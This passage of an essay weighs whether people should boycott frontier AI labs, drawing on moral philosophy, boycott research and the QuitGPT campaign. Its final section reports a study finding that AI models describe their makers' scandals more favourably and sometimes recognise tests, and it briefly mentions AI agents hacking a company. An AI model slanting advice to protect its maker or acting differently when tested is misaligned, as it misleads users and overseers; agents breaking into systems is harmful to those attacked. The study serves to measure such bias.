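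Other critics reject one of Marcus's assumptions without addressing him. In Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, the Stanford lecturer Jerry Kaplan calls extinction by AI a "made-up risk" and compares it to an alien landing. Marcus would partly agree, but Kaplan does count biological warfare as a real danger, and Marcus worries that AI will make it easier.

Cecile (2026), in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, had argued in June that AI threatens terrible harm but that people can't boycott it out of existence. Marcus wants only a pause, but Cecile's doubt that enough people would join applies to him too. A year earlier, Willison (2025) had quoted the technologist Anil Dash, who agreed with most criticism of AI but thought that scathing posts had done nothing to slow its spread, partly because companies bundle it with other software.

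### Whether to wait for other people

People worried about AI risk were arguing about a boycott long before Marcus. Soon after ChatGPT Plus went on sale in 2023, a member of an online forum listed three reasons to refuse it and three reasons to pay. Refusing would avoid adding to the danger, make it easier to start conversations about it, and follow the example of animal activists who don't eat meat. Paying would help people understand AI and earn more money for safety charities, and a personal boycott might distract from lobbying, which matters more.

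One reader replied that the case for a boycott would be stronger if there were a movement to recruit people and lobby politicians. Another doubted that a mass movement would know what to ask for, when even experts in AI policy weren't sure. The QuitGPT campaign and Marcus's call have since partly answered the first reader, but the second still has a point. In 2026, about 150 French public figures, including the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux, called for a boycott of generative AI because they fear it will weaken young people's minds and make them emotionally dependent (Clubic, *Près de 150 personnalités appellent au boycott de l'IA générative*, 2026). A lab could respond to them with a stricter version for teenagers, and to Marcus with a more reliable model, without slowing development.

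If a boycott is meant to change what a lab does, whether someone has a duty to join depends on how many others are likely to. Suppose a lab will drop its next model if ten million subscribers leave, and the model's expected harm is 8,000 deaths, as in the earlier illustration. If anywhere between five and fifteen million other people might join, and each total is equally likely, one more person has a 1 in 10 million chance of bringing the total to ten million. Joining then prevents an expected 0.0008 deaths, the same as the expected harm of a subscription in that illustration. If nobody expects more than 50,000 people to join, one more person's chance is practically zero.

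Her chance of changing the outcome is also practically zero if thirty million people are certain to join. But if she stays out, they make the sacrifice while she enjoys both the safer world and the chatbot. Most people would call that unfair, for the same reason they disapprove of fare dodgers on a train that will run anyway. So there can be a duty to join a boycott that is sure to succeed, out of fairness to the other boycotters.

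When a boycott's success is uncertain, Nefsky's account of helping gives a customer a further reason to join, since the outcome is still open and depends on people like her. If almost nobody else will join, she may still refuse to pay in order to preserve her integrity, but it is difficult to see how she could owe it to anyone to take part in a campaign that will fail.

A customer could find out whether a boycott will fail before joining it. Organisers could ask people to promise that they will cancel if a million others make the same promise, and to do nothing until then. She would lose nothing by signing unless the boycott became large enough to matter. Someone who believes that the labs are endangering everyone, and who says she would cancel if others did, has no good excuse for refusing to sign. A million subscriptions at $20 a month come to $240 million a year, which wouldn't cripple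 a frontier lab, but the campaign could set the number higher.

### When a job depends on the tool

Most users don't value chatbots enough for losing them to be much of an excuse for not joining a boycott. A translator whose clients expect the speed that AI makes possible has a much better excuse. If she would lose $6,000 a year by cancelling a $240 subscription, she would lose $25 for every dollar she kept from the lab.

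In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), Peter Singer argued that people ought to prevent something very bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. On the earlier invented figures, her subscription did either $8,000 or $80 of expected harm a year, depending on how dangerous the next model was. Under Singer's principle, she ought to cancel and bear the loss if the first figure is right, but can keep her subscription if the second is. It seems harsh to ask her to give up $6,000 when she can't know which figure is right.

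Another philosopher, Liam Murphy, thinks people don't have to sacrifice more than they would if everyone did their share. If all translators stopped using AI, clients would have to accept the old deadlines and prices, and the translator might lose very little. She would lose $6,000 only because her competitors kept their subscriptions. On Murphy's view, she doesn't have to accept that loss, but she should be ready to cancel if they do.

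The French signatories address their appeal to everyone who isn't forced to use AI. Marcus makes no such exception in his call, though he concedes in *The growing AI backlash* that AI has clear value in coding. A programmer could reasonably ask whether he expects her to give it up as well. Campaigners who wanted people like her to join could pay them something for the work they lose, as unions do in a strike.

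Having to use AI at work doesn't excuse using it for everything else, and the translator could still tell her clients why she would prefer longer deadlines.

### One lab or all of them

A boycott of one lab is easier to join than a boycott of every lab, because customers can switch to a rival, but for the same reason it may do little to reduce the risk. It can still be worthwhile if that lab is clearly worse than the rest or has done something specific that it could stop doing.

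A boycott of one company can reasonably demand changes the company can make by itself, such as the outside tests and prompt notices that corporate buyers could ask for. If it demands that the company stop training larger models, the company will answer that its rivals would carry on regardless. A boycott over the pace of the whole industry should therefore include every frontier lab, including Anthropic, even though some people became its customers because they thought it was careful. It could ask the labs to carry out the joint slowdown that several of their leaders have already endorsed. That demand is clearer than a demand for reliability, and the labs can hardly call it absurd.

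Boycotters could also promise to return to the first lab that meets their conditions. This would give each lab a reason to meet them before the others do. A boycott gives a lab no reason to change if the lab will lose its customers whatever it does.

A boycott of every lab wouldn't hurt them equally, however. OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money from selling AI, while Google and Meta earn most of theirs from advertising and could keep paying for AI research even if every chatbot subscriber left. To put the same pressure on Google, people would also have to give up its search engine, email and maps, and many who would happily cancel Gemini would not go that far. The boycott might then weaken OpenAI and Anthropic and leave frontier AI development to Google and Meta.

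## What boycotts have achieved, from sportswear to ChatGPT

Nobody knows what a boycott of every frontier lab would do, but researchers have studied many boycotts of single companies. They have measured how often the companies gave in, how much money they lost and, in one case, what happened to the workers the campaigners wanted to help. The companies sold things like cars, beer and running shoes, so these findings are only a rough guide to how an AI lab would react.

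### Why companies give in

Brayden King, a management professor at Northwestern University, thinks boycotts seldom work the way most organisers hope, with customers leaving and the company changing its ways to win them back. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), he studied boycotts of American companies that major national newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when the press covered the boycott heavily, and coverage mattered more if the company's reputation had recently fallen. He concluded that boycotts get their influence mainly from "their ability to damage corporate reputations".

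*The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) examined what moved share prices and what attracted reporters, using data on 133 boycotts of 177 companies, according to Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). A company's share price fell by an average of 0.5% after a boycott was announced, and by another 0.7% for each day the boycott stayed in the national press. About a quarter of the boycotts won a concession.

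The success rate for all boycotts is probably lower, because King counted only those that were reported in at least one of five national newspapers. Some of the concessions were also small. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement that showed a black man with a gold Toyota logo on his tooth. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and promised to spend more with minority-owned businesses. A Christian group boycotted Burger King for sponsoring television programmes the group thought indecent. Burger King gave up even less than Toyota. After two months it bought newspaper advertisements defending its support for "traditional American values on television". Holding back its next model would be a much larger concession for an AI lab than changing its advertising.

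A boycott might still hurt a lab through its share price. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price, so if King's average held, one day of national coverage would lower its value by 0.7%, or about $10.5 billion. Losing a million subscribers would cost it $240 million a year in revenue, or $5.3 billion of its value at the 22 times revenue that investors paid. The day of coverage would therefore do as much damage as two million cancellations. But an AI lab is in the news every day anyway, and Anthropic's shareholders bought in after it had warned them that AI could pose existential risks, so another bad headline may not worry them much.

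King also found that companies near the top of *Fortune* magazine's list of the most admired companies got 4.4 times as much boycott coverage as companies that weren't on it. He advises admired companies to concede early. In an AI boycott, a lab with a reputation for caution would attract more coverage than a lab with a bad reputation, so campaigners who wanted results might target the more careful lab, which seems backwards.

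Boycotts got more coverage if a large, established organisation ran them, if people demonstrated or if a celebrity endorsed them. None of these affected the initial fall in the share price. Marcus, a well-known critic, called for an AI boycott with no organisation behind him, whereas the French appeal had a Nobel laureate among its signatories.

King, of Northwestern University, said in 2017 that the typical boycott has little effect on sales, according to Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* Some people denounce a company but keep buying from it out of habit. Others were never customers, like the animal rights activists who boycott KFC. Many people who dislike AI have never paid for it either, so they have no $20-a-month OpenAI subscription to cancel. King added that so many groups were now calling boycotts that a company might do better to wait for media attention to pass.

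More recent data support him on sales. Danye Wang of the University of Iowa used card records and shop-visit counts to see how consumers reacted to controversies at more than 500 firms between 2018 and 2020. She found that consumer campaigns rarely succeed and that shareholders, suppliers and regulators may have much more power (Tippie College of Business, *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave with more social consciousness*). But Amazon, one of Anthropic's main suppliers, would lose money if the lab grew more slowly.

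### Higher pay in Indonesian factories

Powell, who defends sweatshops, used Harrison and Scorse's research to show that Indonesian workers lost jobs because of a higher minimum wage. Harrison and Scorse also measured the effect of the campaigns against sweatshops, and those results are much more favorable to the activists.

In the 1990s, dozens of factories in Indonesia made goods for Nike, Reebok and Adidas (Harrison and Scorse, 2006, *Improving the conditions of workers?*). Activists organised workers, publicised factory conditions and urged Western consumers to care about them. Not all of these campaigns were boycotts. Companies like Nike mostly feared what customers might think, so Harrison and Scorse's study tests the threat of a boycott as much as a boycott itself.

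The higher minimum wage applied to every manufacturer, whereas activists concentrated on textiles, clothing and footwear. To separate the effects of the two, Harrison and Scorse (2004), in *Moving Up or Moving Out?*, compared pay growth in foreign-owned and exporting plants in those three industries with pay growth in similar plants in other industries, before and after the campaigns began.

The minimum wage raised the real pay of unskilled workers by an estimated 25% between 1990 and 1996, and pay rose by a further 10 to 20% in the industries the activists targeted. The minimum wage reduced unskilled employment by as much as 10 percentage points, but the campaigns didn't reduce it. Targeted plants were more likely to close, but the surviving plants hired enough people to make up for the lost jobs.

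The published version, *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010), reports much the same pattern. In the targeted plants, real wages rose a lot, investment and profits fell, and smaller plants were more likely to close, but there was no significant effect on employment. So the job losses that Powell describes came from the law, and it would be unfair to blame consumers who complained to Nike. The activists may deserve a little of the blame and the credit, because they may have encouraged the American government to press Indonesia for the law.

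The economists identified targets by industry and ownership, so something else that raised pay in exporting shoe factories could have affected the result. They checked several other possible causes, including new technology and changes in the exchange rate, and still found the wage gains.

Their paper also describes how a factory decides whether to obey a minimum wage law. It will break the law if

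(1 − μ) × (profit at the low wage − profit at the minimum wage) > μ × F

where μ is the probability that somebody catches it and F is the penalty. If low wages save a factory $1 million a year and the chance of getting caught is 20%, it gains an expected $800,000 by cheating, and the penalty has to exceed $4 million to deter it. Harrison and Scorse think a factory makes a similar choice when activists threaten it with bad publicity. A campaign can improve the odds by making exposure more likely or more expensive.

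Because a frontier lab already releases its models publicly, it only has to compare the cost of delaying a release with the cost of a boycott. Suppose a three-month delay would lose a lab $5 billion in sales. For a boycott to match that loss through subscriptions alone, about 21 million people paying $20 a month would have to cancel for a year. Sportswear companies could meet activists' demands for far less money because, as Coakley and Kates argued, better wages for the people who sew a shoe add little to its price.

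Harrison and Scorse treat reduced investment as a drawback of the Indonesian campaigns, but people who want AI to develop more slowly would see reduced investment in AI as a success.

### The boycott that did cut sales

In April 2023 the beer brand Bud Light paid for a social media post by Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer, and conservative commentators called for a boycott. Many boycotts end within weeks, but this one did lasting damage.

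Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu (2024), in *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later*, used purchase records from 150,000 American households. In the first three months of the boycott, spending on Bud Light was about 28% lower than in the same months of earlier years. It fell by 32% in counties that lean Republican and by 22% in counties that lean Democratic. By the last three months of 2023, the overall drop had reached 32%, partly because the gap between Republican and Democratic counties had narrowed. The researchers think spending in Democratic counties fell further because shops and bars gave Bud Light less space once it was selling badly, so fewer people saw it, rather than because many Democrats joined the boycott late.

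The economist Aljoscha Janssen studied regular Bud Light drinkers in a different panel of households. *The impact of the 2023 Bud Light boycott on alcohol purchases* (2026) compares the purchases of 585 households that had bought at least 18 litres of Bud Light in both 2021 and 2022 with those of other households after the boycott. The regular buyers cut their Bud Light purchases by 34 to 37%, or about 160 ounces a month. They bought 70 to 90 ounces more of other beers but no more wine or spirits, and their total alcohol purchases fell by 5.5 to 7.5%.

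About half the lost sales went to other beers, and the beer industry lost the rest. If AI subscribers behaved the same way, a person who cancelled a $20-a-month ChatGPT plan would on average send $10 a month to another lab, and frontier labs as a group would lose the other $10. The share going to other labs may well be higher, because AI subscribers have little loyalty to any one lab.

A group linked to the conservative activist Leonard Leo also reportedly gave $350,000 to Consumers' Research, which played a central role in the Bud Light boycott, according to Fortune (2024). By July 2024 Bud Light had fallen from America's best-selling beer to third place. Michelob Ultra, which had just overtaken it, comes from the same brewer.

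Liaukonyte and her co-authors explain why Bud Light was so vulnerable to a boycott. Its drinkers included many Republicans and many Democrats, so any political stance was likely to annoy some of them. Light beers also taste much alike, and people who drank socially were more likely to stop buying it than people who drank at home. ChatGPT users can switch to a rival almost as easily, but a subscription is more private than a beer in a bar. ChatGPT also has no shelf space in shops to lose. The nearest equivalent would be employers no longer providing it to staff, which would cost OpenAI far more than the original cancellations.

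The same researchers had studied Goya, a food company boycotted in 2020 after its chief executive praised President Trump. Some of Trump's admirers bought Goya's beans to oppose the boycott, and it failed. Only 7% of American households bought the brand regularly enough to boycott it, whereas anybody could buy a tin in support, as the marketing professor Anna Tuchman points out in Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company’s Bottom Line?* In April 2026 about 2.4% of American cardholders were paying OpenAI, so a boycott of ChatGPT would have the same weakness. AI enthusiasts could subscribe to support the company, and many more people could start paying than could stop.

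### QuitGPT

QuitGPT, the best-known boycott of an AI company, began as a protest against a large donation that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had made to a group that supports President Trump. The organisers asked people to stop using ChatGPT. They gained a bigger grievance when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon, just after Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on military use.

The organisers reported 17,000 pledges at first, then 700,000, then 1.5 million and finally 2.5 million. No one outside the campaign has verified these counts. A pledge is also only a promise to leave, and many who pledged may have had no subscription to cancel. About a quarter of American AI users in the 2026 survey had a paid plan. If a quarter of the 2.5 million each cancelled a $20-a-month subscription, OpenAI would lose about $150 million a year, or 1% of its 2025 revenue. If all 2.5 million had been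 paying, it would lose $600 million, or nearly 5%.

Two figures circulate for the rise in ChatGPT app uninstalls after the Pentagon deal, 295% (almost four times as many) and "almost 600%" (almost seven times as many). Both could be accurate if they compare different days, or if one compares a day with the day before and the other with a longer average. Neither measures how many people left. A fourfold rise from 10,000 uninstalls a day means 30,000 more, and from 100,000 it means 300,000 more. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription, so some of those people may have gone on paying.

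ChatGPT grew from nearly 900 million weekly users in December 2025 to 1.2 billion in September 2026, a gain of about 120 times the number of pledges that the QuitGPT campaign claimed. It might have grown slightly more without the campaign. Weekly users include everyone on the free version, so the count could rise even if subscribers left. Still, a boycott that had driven many people away would probably show up in it.

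Some of those who left switched to Claude, but they can explain only a little of Anthropic's growth because it earns most of its money from businesses. In the April card records, OpenAI still had almost five times as many paying American households as Anthropic.

It is hard to credit the boycott with any change OpenAI made to the Pentagon deal, because critics who had never paid for ChatGPT were attacking the deal at the same time, and Anthropic's refusal gave reporters an obvious comparison. If King is right, bad press would have worried OpenAI more than the cancellations did. The boycott's main contribution may have been to help keep the story in the news.

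QuitGPT is weak evidence of how a boycott over catastrophic risk would go. Its supporters were angry about a donation and a military contract, and switching to Claude or Gemini resolves those complaints. Switching doesn't address the fear that the race between the labs will end in disaster, and it may make the race closer. Recruiting would also be harder, because organisers would have to explain why a product that helps with e-mails might lead to a catastrophe, whereas anyone can understand a donation to a politician they dislike.

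### Narrow and easy

The historian Rutger Bregman has argued that successful boycotts pick one target and ask people to do something simple. The Bud Light boycott fits this description very well, since drinkers had to avoid only one brand and could usually find another beer on the same shelf. King likewise found that the most successful boycotts tend to bring a lot of press attention to a single well-known company.

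But Goya was also a single brand, and its beans were easy to avoid, yet that boycott failed. Liaukonyte and her co-authors found more evidence of political shopping for Goya's canned beans than for its distinctive spice blends, which suggests that ease matters but isn't enough. Famous successes alone can't test the rule, because many narrow, easy boycotts may have failed without anybody writing about them.

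People worried about AI risk would find Bregman's advice hard to follow. A narrow boycott would mostly send money to rival labs, and a boycott of every lab would no longer be easy.

Scott Galloway, who teaches marketing at New York University, tried the broad approach with Resist and Unsubscribe. His campaign asked people to cancel subscriptions to several large technology companies at once to protest the Trump administration. A broad campaign lets someone who needs one service take part by canceling another. But each company gets only part of the attention and can assume the protest is about something else. Galloway's target was the government, so the companies couldn't have ended the boycott by changing how they make their products.

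Both approaches also leave most of some labs' revenue untouched. Industry estimates put consumer subscriptions at roughly 20% of Anthropic's revenue and 60% of OpenAI's. If half of Anthropic's subscribers left, it would lose about a tenth of its revenue. Its revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026, and at that pace it would make up the loss in less than four weeks. OpenAI would lose about 30% of its revenue if half its subscribers left, a serious loss for any company.

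A consumer boycott could hurt Anthropic more if it spread to the companies that buy most of its tokens. People who quit an app at home might ask their employers to switch as well, and an employer who already has two suppliers could easily agree. But employers want reliable software and would probably need a better reason than their staff's dislike of the seller. Bregman's rule would apply here too, because a purchasing department could much more easily agree not to renew a contract unless outside experts have tested the model than agree to stop using AI.

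### Campaigns against AI systems

People have made AI companies and their customers back down without a boycott. Pi and colleagues sorted the outcomes of their 43 cases into four kinds: some people won compensation or another remedy for themselves, some campaigns changed the AI system, some changed a policy, and some achieved little or remained unresolved.

The clearest victories came where it was obvious who was being harmed. British students made the government withdraw an algorithm that had set their A-level grades, which decide university places. In Indiana and Missouri, local activists blocked data centres. Those campaigns came closest to affecting how fast labs can build, because a lab can't train a larger model without somewhere to put the computers. The activists were opposing a specific building, and the people who would have to live beside it had a reason to take part.

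Other targets refused. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, didn't pay fines under European privacy law, and regulators struggled to make it pay because it had no offices or assets in the European Union. Companies also denied responsibility, played down the harm, defended the algorithm, kept their systems secret or offered a small concession to buy time. Pi and her co-authors therefore advise campaigners to keep up the pressure after a promise until the company has carried it out. Anthropic's pledge to pause, which it later changed, is a good example of why.

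Campaigns did better when people could see the harm and say who had caused it. Catastrophic risk is hard to see and hard to attribute. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the harm and the culprit were both clear, so a campaign about that incident might have had better prospects than one about extinction. It could have asked OpenAI to pay for the damage or to let outsiders inspect its tests. OpenAI could have met either demand, though neither would have stopped the race.

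Marcus's call of September 2026 is the closest thing so far to a boycott over catastrophic risk, and there is no sign yet that it has cost the labs anything. Ten weeks later, investors bought about $79 billion of Anthropic's shares.

### Asking a chatbot about its maker

Someone deciding whether to boycott a chatbot may well ask the chatbot itself. For example, a subscriber who reads that OpenAI's agents have hacked a company can paste the article into ChatGPT and ask whether she should cancel. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether she would get a fair answer.

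Finke and Casper collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies, mostly from the *New York Times* and the technology forum Hacker News. They gave the stories to 21 models, three from each company, with 25 kinds of request, such as asking whether an article was correct or how it reflected on the company. Other AI models scored each answer from 1 to 5 on its language, content and completeness, without being given the name of the company whose model wrote it. Finke and Casper published their hypotheses and methods in advance, so they couldn't choose a convenient test after seeing the results.

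Their partiality measure compares how favourably a company's models describe its own scandals with how they describe those of other companies, adjusting for how serious each scandal is and how lenient each model is in general. A score of 0 means the models show no bias for or against their maker, while a score of 1 would mean they always defend it and always condemn its rivals.

| Company | Partiality |
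|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 |
| Meta | −0.003 |
| Google | −0.011 |

The results for xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI are very unlikely to be due to chance, while those for the other three companies are consistent with no partiality. On the five-point scale, xAI's score is about 0.6 of a point and OpenAI's is less than 0.15. A subscriber would probably never notice a difference that small in one answer, but millions of people get answers from the same model.

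One prompt asked the models to recommend, without hedging, how the user should change her dealings with a company. Given a blogger's complaint that Anthropic had taken more than a month to sort out a bill, Claude Opus 4.7 included "Keep your subscription" in its reply. Given a post about an OpenAI model that had invented grades for applicants to medical training, GPT-5.5 included "Do not boycott". Finke and Casper chose these as extreme cases, so they aren't typical. The advice also isn't clearly wrong, since a late reply about a bill is a poor reason to boycott a company.

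They can't tell why the partiality exists. A company could train its models to protect it on purpose, or by accident, for example by training them on its employees' writing. A model might also develop the habit by itself. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they don't want this. Anthropic says Claude shouldn't privilege the company's interests when deciding how to help, and OpenAI says its models must not steer users towards an agenda of their own.

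At all four companies, the newest models were the least partial. The problem may be shrinking, but newer models are also better at recognising a test. Claude models mentioned the possibility of a test in at least 23 answers, usually when a story was too recent for them to know about.

Finke and Casper suggest that journalists and researchers use models from more than one company, or none, for politically sensitive work. A customer can do the same and ask Gemini about Anthropic, or Claude about Google. She should still read the original story, because Grok, for example, may be as unreliable about OpenAI as it is about xAI. The partiality score doesn't show whether a model is too easy on its maker, too hard on its maker's rivals, or both.
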